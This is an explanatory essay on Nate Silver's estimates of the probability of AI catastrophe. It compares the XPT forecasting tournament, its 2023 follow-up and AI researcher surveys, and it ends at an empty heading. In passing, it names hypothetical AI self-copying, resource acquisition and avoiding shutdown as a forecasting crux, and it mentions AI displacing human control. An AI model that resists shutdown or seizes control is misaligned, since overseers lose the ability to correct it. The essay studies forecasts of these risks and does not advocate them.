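# Nate Silver's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe

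## What is p(doom), and what did the forecasting tournament behind Silver's discussion find?

Nate Silver is an American statistician who became known for forecasting US elections at FiveThirtyEight, the website he founded. He is also a serious poker player, and his 2024 book *On the Edge* is about people who take calculated risks for a living. He includes many of the people who build AI or worry about it in that group. In January 2025, he put his own p(doom) at 5 to 10 percent in Silver Bulletin, the newsletter he now writes.

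P(doom) is short for "probability of doom" and means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. The term started among rationalists, an online community with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and spread more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In October 2026, the economist Tim Harford called it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had recently written that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Harford criticizes p(doom) figures as something people make up when the question has too many parts to keep in mind.

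People also use p(doom) to mean different outcomes. Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies within ten years. Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, said in 2023 that there was about a 50 percent chance of a much broader outcome, in which humanity irreversibly botches its future within ten years of building powerful AI. For extinction alone, he said about 20 percent. His ten years begin only when someone builds such AI, so we can't tell from the two men's numbers who is more worried. Some of the spread does reflect real disagreement. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts p(doom) below 0.01 percent, while the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it above 95 percent, and that gap is too large to be explained by different definitions.

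People's estimates of p(doom) are comparable only if everyone answers the same question about the same outcome by the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of skilled forecasters, asked such questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Silver draws on the tournament in *On the Edge* and offers his own explanation for the gap between its two groups.

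### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to the end of October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions but are usually not specialists in the subject. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Rose Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped. Only about 30 of the experts were AI experts, which affects how much weight to give their median.

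Participants first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups to discuss their answers. After that, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, and everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments. The institute divides the process into four stages.

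Forecasters can't be paid for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the money. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they were scored on how close those predictions came. The hope is that people who predict others' forecasts well are also good at forecasting events. There is some evidence that the two skills go together over short periods, but very little about long ones. To encourage persuasion, the institute offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted the others' forecasts well.

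The XPT defined two outcomes. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humans die within five years. Extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or brings the global population below 5,000. Both definitions depend on how many people die, so neither would cover a case in which AI systems took permanent control of the world but left eight billion people alive, though many people who quote a p(doom) would count that as doom.

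### The forecasts for AI

These are the medians, the middle answer in each group, as Hadshar gives them.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

On extinction by 2100 the AI experts were about eight times as worried as the superforecasters, and on catastrophe between five and six times.

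Some accounts of the tournament give the experts' extinction figure as 3.9 percent, but the institute's own breakdown in Hadshar gives 3 percent, and no expert median in it is 3.9. One possible explanation is the small sample. With 29 answers, the median is a single person's forecast, and it fell to 2 percent when the institute looked only at the 21 AI experts who also answered a survey after the tournament. A writer who counted a slightly different set of experts, or used their forecasts from a different stage, could easily get a median a point away. The 3 percent figure is the better one to use, though either number is roughly an order of magnitude above the superforecasters' figure.

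The headline figures in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* are higher because they combine all causes. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed least about nuclear war and most about AI.

The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent for nuclear weapons and 2.13 percent for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

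A figure as low as 0.38 percent may depend partly on how the question was asked. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in so many") than when it asked for percentages. Replying to a reader below the announcement, one of the institute's staff thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is probably right, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the eightfold gap.

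### Why so few minds changed

Participants argued for months, with money on offer for persuading others, but barely changed their views. The institute reports that this was true even of the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially shifted the other's views. They find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their view, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades.

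Participants who gave low estimates said that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to reach, and that humans would fight back. Those who gave high estimates listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and technologies not yet invented as possible means, and pointed out that an AI might only have to succeed once.

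Different expectations about how fast AI will advance explain part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts, but not all of it. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' median rose from 2 percent to 6 percent, still six times as high as the superforecasters'.

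Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predicted other people's answers, may be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' lower estimates. In both groups, the participants who scored best gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent, which is below the superforecasters' overall median. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored well because they were better at predicting one another, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

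The makeup of the groups may also matter. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which extinction risk is a central concern, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They had argued in written threads with a dozen mostly anonymous users, and one recalled that feedback arrived so late he had forgotten his own reasoning.

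The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation, that many participants may have barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, may have been too little time to absorb them. If so, spending more time on AI alone should bring the two sides closer together.

### The 2023 follow-up

The institute tried this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts, recruited through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The two groups represent the ends of the debate, so the concerned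 group's numbers are not a guide to what AI experts in general think.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their main job was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's beliefs about an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study's definition of that outcome again differs from the XPT's. It covers extinction and also a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

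The median forecast rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end among sceptics, and fell from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants. Even these changes overstate the effect of discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. Alexander's explanation fits these results poorly, because the participants engaged at length and could summarise each other's arguments well, yet still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred.

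Differences about the near future did not explain much either. One of the best cruxes that the 22 participants found in two months was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if it did not, because several years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should shrink the median pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of around 5 percent.

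The two groups' forecasts of long-run risk were closer. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant work by 2100 (90 percent for the median sceptic, 88 for the median concerned participant). The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, to a wider set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The sceptics expected the danger to be spread over centuries. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

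Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to starting assumptions that have little to do with AI itself. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, where the sceptics wanted to see a demonstration. This explanation fits fairly well with the XPT results, in which people who gave high estimates of AI risk tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too.

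None of this made the sceptics complacent. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one of them wrote.

### How the short-run questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

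| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the true outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These results don't necessarily mean that the experts understand AI better, or that their 3 percent estimate deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

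The results on other questions weaken this conclusion. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other extending the current trend.

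The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their long-run forecasts of risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. Good short-run forecasters were about as worried about extinction as bad ones, so the scores so far do not show which group to trust.

The AI results do undermine the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI would move. When they were told to assume AGI by 2070, their risk estimate rose to 1 percent. A superforecaster who now accepts much shorter timelines, and changes nothing else, would end up around 1 percent, still below the experts. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the experts gave it 9 percent.

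### The 2026 panel

The gap between experts and superforecasters on timelines has since more or less closed. The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with a larger and different set of people. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined strictly as a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the institute in June 2026, reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

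The two groups also gave nearly the same answers on Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their effect on society. Experts saw a 35 percent chance that AI would match the effect of electricity by 2040, and superforecasters saw a 34 percent chance. Both groups saw a further chance of about one third that its effect would be greater.

The 2023 study shows why a date for AGI should not be treated as a forecast of extinction. Its sceptics and its concerned participants agreed almost exactly on the chance of powerful AI by 2100 but disagreed sharply about whether it would destroy humanity.

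In the panel's next round, in May and June 2026, the institute asked a question closer to the XPT's, about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 5 percent by 2100. The forecasts depended heavily on the pace of AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's write-up of that round, gives an expert median of 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The XPT's AI experts gave 12 percent in 2022, but they were 30 different people, many of them probably recruited from circles already worried about AI, so the drop to 5 percent may reflect who answered more than any change of mind.

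## How does On the Edge explain the gap, and what probability does Silver give there?

*On the Edge* ends with AI, after covering poker, sports betting, venture capital and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was convicted of fraud. Silver told Walt Hickey in *Nate Silver, On The Edge* that AI was a fairly minor part of his original outline.

In *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a former sports bettor who now writes about AI, lists Silver's main sources on AI. They are OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman; roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee; Yudkowsky; Scott Alexander; Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting when AI will transform the economy. Silver also talked to Mowshowitz. Most of these people are rationalists or close to them, so Silver heard the case for worry from people who had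 spent years on it.

### AI and the River

Silver describes two rival elites, the River and the Village. The River consists of analytical, competitive people who take calculated risks, from poker professionals to venture capitalists and effective altruists. The Village is the progressive establishment in government, the media and academia, which he considers more cautious and more attached to consensus. Most of the people building AI belong to the River, and so do many of those who fear AI.

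Riverians think in terms of expected value, the average of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Altman reasoned this way when Silver interviewed him in mid-2022. He said AI could go catastrophically wrong, but he expected it to end global poverty and lengthen lives, so he thought the risk was worth taking.

Bankman-Fried took the same reasoning much further. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would repeatedly press a button with even odds of destroying the world or making it slightly more than twice as good. Each press raises the expected value. If the world is worth 1 today, a 50% chance of a world worth 2.01 has an expected value of 1.005. But after ten presses, the world has only about a one in a thousand chance of still existing. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), Silver said Bankman-Fried was almost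 proud of how likely he was to ruin himself. Silver's own rule is to maximise expected return while keeping the risk of ruin very low.

### Why Silver sides with the AI experts

Rob Wiblin interviewed Silver in September 2024 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Wiblin was surprised that Silver would probably go with the XPT's AI experts over its superforecasters. Wiblin remembered the two groups' estimates as roughly 2 percent and 0.2 percent (the medians for extinction by 2100 were 3 percent and 0.38 percent).

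Silver replied that specialists usually know more than outsiders but have worse habits of judgement. They may never have studied forecasting, and they may be too close to the subject or have a stake in the answer. He thinks AI experts are an exception, because many of them have absorbed the rationalist community's lessons about cognitive bias. On this view, they already do what superforecasters do and also know the subject.

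The tournament's results give this some support, since the experts as a whole have been about as accurate as the superforecasters so far. But the ties Silver relies on also create a selection problem, which Wiblin raised immediately. People may have become AI experts because they were already worried about AI, and knowing about cognitive biases does not undo that. Silver accepted the point and cited surveys by the researcher Katja Grace, which also cover engineers who do not work on safety. He recalled that some of the surveys' medians reached 5 or 10 percent.

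Silver's own method for comparing forecasters gives the XPT experts only a modest edge on AI. He argues that a single result can show which of two forecasts is better if their probabilities were far enough apart. In 2016, his model gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance and a rival model gave about 0.1 percent, so Trump's win favoured Silver's model by a factor of about 290. The same calculation for AI's gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad favours the experts by a factor of less than four. The other AI questions add less evidence than they seem to, because someone who underestimates AI progress will tend to get them all wrong.

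Silver also writes that tournament participants who disagreed about AI "really didn't get along". Peter McCluskey, who took part, disputes this in *Book review*, a post on his blog, Bayesian Investor, saying he got along well with the people he disagreed with and thought everyone who argued about AI was sane and fairly competent. He isn't sure whether the mistake is Silver's or Tetlock's.

McCluskey is only one participant, and the organisers had split people into teams, so he could have missed quarrels. Still, his account fits the 2023 follow-up, where the two sides understood each other well and hardly changed their views, which suggests that the gap doesn't depend on bad relations.

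He also explains why he found it hard to persuade anyone. His belief that AI will be transformative within about a decade rests on many small observations, mostly from using AI systems, such as how quickly they went from narrow tools to general ones. He could turn these into numbers, but he expected sceptics to suspect he had picked them to fit his conclusion. He was frustrated by which evidence the other forecasters spent their time on, though he concedes that good forecasters have to resist most attempts to redirect their attention.

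### The Technological Richter Scale

Silver's most useful contribution to the debate is probably a scale for how much a technology changes the world. As on the Richter scale for earthquakes, each level is ten times as powerful as the one below and about a tenth as common. Mowshowitz quotes Silver's definitions at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

| Level | What it means | Silver's examples |
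|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea someone uses but never spreads | A family's way of brining chicken |
| 3 | An idea on the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention somebody pays for | A first commercial sale |
| 5 | An important product in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | Disruption in one field, with some wider effects | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
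| 7 | A leading invention of the decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for invention of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | A new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s on the scale, but Mowshowitz thinks it is a low 6 at best. The top of the scale matters more for AI. McCluskey reports that sceptics expect AI to reach at most 8 this century, while worried people expect something like 10, and almost nobody expects it to stop between 8.5 and 9.5. Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI stopping at 9, because a technology that powerful would soon help build the next one.

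Two people can therefore disagree about extinction before they discuss alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Silver's book includes a chart of how good or bad AI's effects might be at each level, and Mowshowitz reads it as giving 50/50 odds at level 10. Suppose two forecasters both accept those odds, treat the bad half as extinction and ignore the risk at lower levels. If one gives AI a 1 percent chance of reaching level 10 by 2100 and the other gives it a 20 percent chance, their p(doom) estimates are 0.5 percent and 10 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of twenty even though the forecasters agree about how dangerous a level 10 AI would be.

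The same calculation also works backwards from the XPT medians. With even odds at level 10, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would imply about a 0.8 percent chance that AI reaches that level by 2100, and the experts' 3 percent would imply a 6 percent chance.

Mowshowitz thinks this describes most of the debate. In his experience, people who say that AI will turn out fine are mostly arguing that it will never reach level 10, and he wishes they would say so. The explanation fits many public arguments about AI, but it fits the XPT less well, because a large gap between its two groups remained even when both assumed AGI by 2070. A superforecaster might reply that AGI could reach only level 8 or 9, but the 2023 follow-up weakens that reply, since its two sides agreed about how capable AI would become and still disagreed about catastrophe.

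Much of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens after AI becomes very powerful. Mowshowitz thinks the odds at level 10 are clearly worse than even. He expects competition to push people and companies to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because anyone who refuses will lose to those who don't. That could leave humans without control even if every system did what its owner wanted.

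The definition of level 10 is also partly circular. Silver's main example is AI taking humanity's dominant position, which many people would already count as doom, but he includes other forms of technological singularity, some of which could go well. A forecaster who considers only the main example is partly estimating p(doom) when they estimate the chance of level 10.

### Yudkowsky, Cotra and the range of 2 to 20 percent

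Silver takes Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom seriously but doesn't adopt it. According to Bayesian Investor, Silver concludes that Yudkowsky is too much of a hedgehog, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's term for someone who knows one big thing, unlike a fox, who knows many things. Silver prefers to consider several less certain models of how AI might turn out, and gives Cotra's views as an example.

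This judgement concerns how Yudkowsky forecasts and does not refute his argument. It matches how Silver builds election models. He told Wiblin that when two reasonable ways of setting up a model give radically different answers, the modeller almost always has to average them somehow.

Averaging across models rules out near-certainty, but it doesn't make the risk small. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Yudkowsky's model is right, and puts the probability of doom at 95 percent if it is and 1 percent if it isn't. The average is 10.4 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the model the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. Someone who rejects Yudkowsky's confidence can therefore easily arrive at a much higher estimate than the superforecasters did.

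While discussing the book with Silver, Wiblin twice put Silver's "risk of doom from AI" at 2 to 20 percent. He first asked whether Silver would spend more on AI risk than donors do now, and Silver said probably more. He later asked how long a delay would be worth accepting to make AI safer. Silver didn't correct the range either time, so it is reasonable to treat it as his view in September 2024.

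It's much less clear what the range refers to. Neither man specified which outcome it covered or by what date. In the same conversation, Silver pointed out that some people's p(doom) includes cases in which humans lose most of their agency, perhaps because AI systems and a few chief executives make 90 percent of the world's decisions. He said this worried him quite a bit too, but didn't say whether his own range included it.

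How Silver's range compares with the XPT depends on whether he meant extinction or catastrophe. The AI experts' medians for 2100, 3 percent for extinction and 12 percent for catastrophe, both fall inside his range. The superforecasters, with whom Silver disagreed, gave 0.38 percent for extinction, which is well below his range, but 2.13 percent for catastrophe, which is just inside it.

Silver's range of 2 to 20 percent is too wide to reduce to a single number on his behalf. The ordinary midpoint is 11 percent and the geometric mean, which treats doubling and halving alike, is about 6.3 percent, but he endorsed neither. The 50/50 odds in his chart apply only if AI reaches level 10, so they are not his p(doom). If doom could happen only at that level and at those odds, his range would imply a 4 to 40 percent chance that AI gets there.

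### Who takes the risk

Despite this range, Silver thinks it would be selfish for people in rich countries to stop AI for decades. He told Wiblin that a halt might be acceptable if every country were as well off as Norway, but most of the world is much poorer. He also worries about slowing economic growth and falling birth rates. He is open to shorter pauses, and he stresses that the world can decide again in ten years. He expected progress to hit some plateaus and thought a very rapid takeoff had become less likely. He said this less than a year before the Olympiad gold, which weakens that part of his case.

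Mowshowitz calls Silver's overall position incomplete but "eminently reasonable". He complains that Silver breaks off the discussion of existential risk abruptly, yet spends a lot of time on the danger of stagnation.

Silver's position is hard to reconcile with his own rule about ruin, because neither a 2 percent nor a 20 percent chance of losing everything is a very low risk. His best answer is that a permanent halt has large downsides too, and that waiting keeps the option of stopping later. But that option helps only if people notice the danger in time and can still stop. The Daily Economy's *Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating* makes a related criticism of the book's structure. Good poker players make constrained bets that let them keep playing, so poker may be a poor guide to a bet that could ruin everyone.

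Dave Karpf (2024), a media scholar at George Washington University, raises a broader objection in *‘On the Edge’ Puts Its Bets in the Wrong Places*, his review for Foreign Policy. In his own summary of the review, he writes that the book lacks "any notion of systemic risk". His target is the gambling economy. He argues that stock trading at least produces useful information about companies, while a better betting line on a basketball game helps nobody, and that Silver celebrates the winners without counting what gambling costs everyone else. The objection is weaker for the AI chapters, where Silver does discuss a risk to everyone, but it still applies to who decides to take that risk. Wiblin pointed out to Silver that people in Nigeria have almost no say in how much risk American AI companies run. Silver didn't dispute this, and brought up the idea of letting randomly chosen citizens make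 such decisions, as on a jury.

In interviews about the book, Silver voiced some doubts about the people making these bets. He told Hickey that success had gone to the heads of the River's members "a little bit" and made them headstrong and cocky. To Wiblin, he described "winners' tilt", a gambler's loss of judgement after a run of successful bets, and gave Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel as examples. He trusts Altman more than he trusted Bankman-Fried, partly because Altman has been open about the danger. He doesn't think Altman would bet the world on a coin flip, but one of his sources thought Altman might do it at 90/10, accepting a 10 percent chance of destroying it.

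## What does the "5 to 10 percent" of January 2025 mean?

Silver published *It's time to come to grips with AI* in his newsletter on 27 January 2025, four months after talking to Wiblin. AI had been in the news all week. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released r1, a reasoning model that Mowshowitz said in *AI #100* (2025) was now his first choice for many tasks. Stargate's backers had announced what they claimed would be $500 billion of private investment in American AI infrastructure. Donald Trump, newly back in office, had repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

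The post is mostly about politics. Silver argued that the political left was failing to take AI seriously, and he sorted people's positions on AI into a two-by-two table. In *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review* (2025), he summarized his main point, that even at the 10th percentile of reasonable expectations, AI will affect society far more than people assume when they dismiss it as a chatbot. That argument doesn't depend on a p(doom), because someone could expect AI to matter as much as electricity, an 8 on Silver's Technological Richter Scale, and still think catastrophe very unlikely.

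### What Silver wrote

Silver gives 5 to 10 percent as "the expert consensus" and calls his own estimate "well in line" with it. The range is therefore his reading of what experts think, and he gives no separate number for himself. "Well in line" could mean 5, 7 or 10 percent, and arguably 4 or 12. Lists of p(doom) figures tend to omit this distinction. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, for example, includes Silver among people who chose their own numbers. The range also falls within the 2 to 20 percent that Wiblin had attributed to him, so the post is not evidence that he had changed his mind.

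Silver means the probability that civilisation destroys itself or enters a dystopia because of misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues goals people didn't intend. This is broader than extinction, but in one respect it is narrower than some uses of p(doom), because it excludes dystopias that misalignment didn't cause, such as one in which a dictator uses perfectly obedient AI to stay in power forever.

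Silver also gives no date, which makes his figure hard to compare with Hubinger's. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 percent per decade, while Hubinger's figure was for a single decade. If Silver meant a century, people could quote both men as saying "10 percent" even though Hubinger's figure implies about ten times as much risk per year.

### Which experts?

The most likely source is the series of surveys led by Katja Grace, which Silver had mentioned to Wiblin. He knew this work well, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) thanks him for his help. In October 2023 the team emailed about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 responded. The survey asked most of them one of three versions, chosen at random, of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly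 permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The medians match the two ends of Silver's range. They fit it better than any figure from the XPT does, but this doesn't prove that he took the range from them.

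If this is the source, the range of 5 to 10 percent is the gap between medians for differently worded questions, though readers would normally take it to show how uncertain experts are or how much they disagree. The higher median is for the narrower event. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end humanity, so a consistent group of people should give it the same probability or a lower one. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5 and 10 percent. This may be partly because people like round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 straight to 10. The means differ much less. Of the three questions, the one about control is closest to Silver's definition, which would favour the top of his range.

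He also seems to have used medians. The means are much higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The median describes the typical researcher well, but someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which gives 14 to 19 percent. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among possible outcomes for humanity. "Extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example, got a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent.

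Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed the extinction question. Other critics note that only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and suspect that those worried about AI were more likely to respond. Grace answers the second criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of people who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else.

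That is a good reply to the charge of bias, though it makes "expert" a slightly strange word for these respondents. They are experts in building AI, but many have barely considered whether it could end civilisation. Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), likewise found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Leaving out the respondents who had barely considered the question probably wouldn't lower the figure, because those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

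Grace concedes that the survey can't separate extinction from permanent disempowerment, and she suspects that extinction accounts for only a small part of the total. The 5 percent is therefore a poor estimate of extinction risk and fits Silver's broader definition better.

Other groups answer very differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that used a slightly altered version of the first question in the table. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. These people had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts think, but they show how much the results of a p(doom) survey depend on who takes it.

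### Is there a consensus?

McCluskey had already questioned the word "consensus" in his review of *On the Edge* for Bayesian Investor. He wrote that it might be too strong, because experts disagree about how likely AI is to go rogue, what form that would take, and even whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. He was responding to Silver's criticism of the Village for ignoring a scientific consensus on AI risk, but the objection applies at least as well to the 2025 post, where Silver attaches a number to the consensus.

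The survey supports him. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, about 42 percent of researchers gave a probability below 5 percent and 38 percent gave 10 percent or more. Only about a fifth were in between. Grace and colleagues describe a "lack of apparent consensus" among AI experts about the future of AI. The XPT's AI experts were at least as divided, with a quarter of them putting the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less and another quarter putting it at 12 percent or more.

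Silver's range doesn't look inflated, since it matches the medians of a survey that reached well beyond the worried people he mostly talked to while writing his book. He could easily have picked up an inflated idea of the consensus from them, because Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Most experts seem to agree that the risk is worth taking seriously, which is all that Silver's political argument requires, but they don't agree that it is 5 to 10 percent. Nearly 58 percent of the researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, and 70 percent thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. McCluskey similarly says that expert opinion on AI differs markedly from reactions to any past innovation.

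### Comparison with the tournament

Silver's range can't come from averaging the extinction estimates of the XPT's two groups. Their medians for 2100 were 0.38 percent and 3 percent, so any weighted average would be at most 3 percent. The simple average is 1.7 percent.

For catastrophe, the superforecasters' median was 2.13 percent and the AI experts' was 12 percent. The simple average is 7.1 percent, near the middle of Silver's range. If *w* is the weight on the AI experts, the combined estimate is 12*w* + 2.13(1 − *w*). It equals 5 percent when *w* is about 0.29 and 10 percent when *w* is about 0.80. Someone could give the superforecasters more than twice as much weight as the experts, or the experts nearly four times as much as the superforecasters, and still get an estimate between 5 and 10 percent.

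Nothing suggests that Silver did this calculation, but it shows how much an estimate depends on which outcome is being forecast. The same forecasters, weighted equally, put the probability of catastrophe about four times as high as that of extinction. Neither outcome quite matches Silver's, because both are defined by the number of deaths, and the XPT's catastrophe includes disasters from which civilisation later recovers.

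Two of the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates for risk from all causes also fall within his range: the experts' 6 percent for extinction and the superforecasters' 9 percent for catastrophe. They don't support his range, because they include risks other than AI.

### Are such numbers any use?

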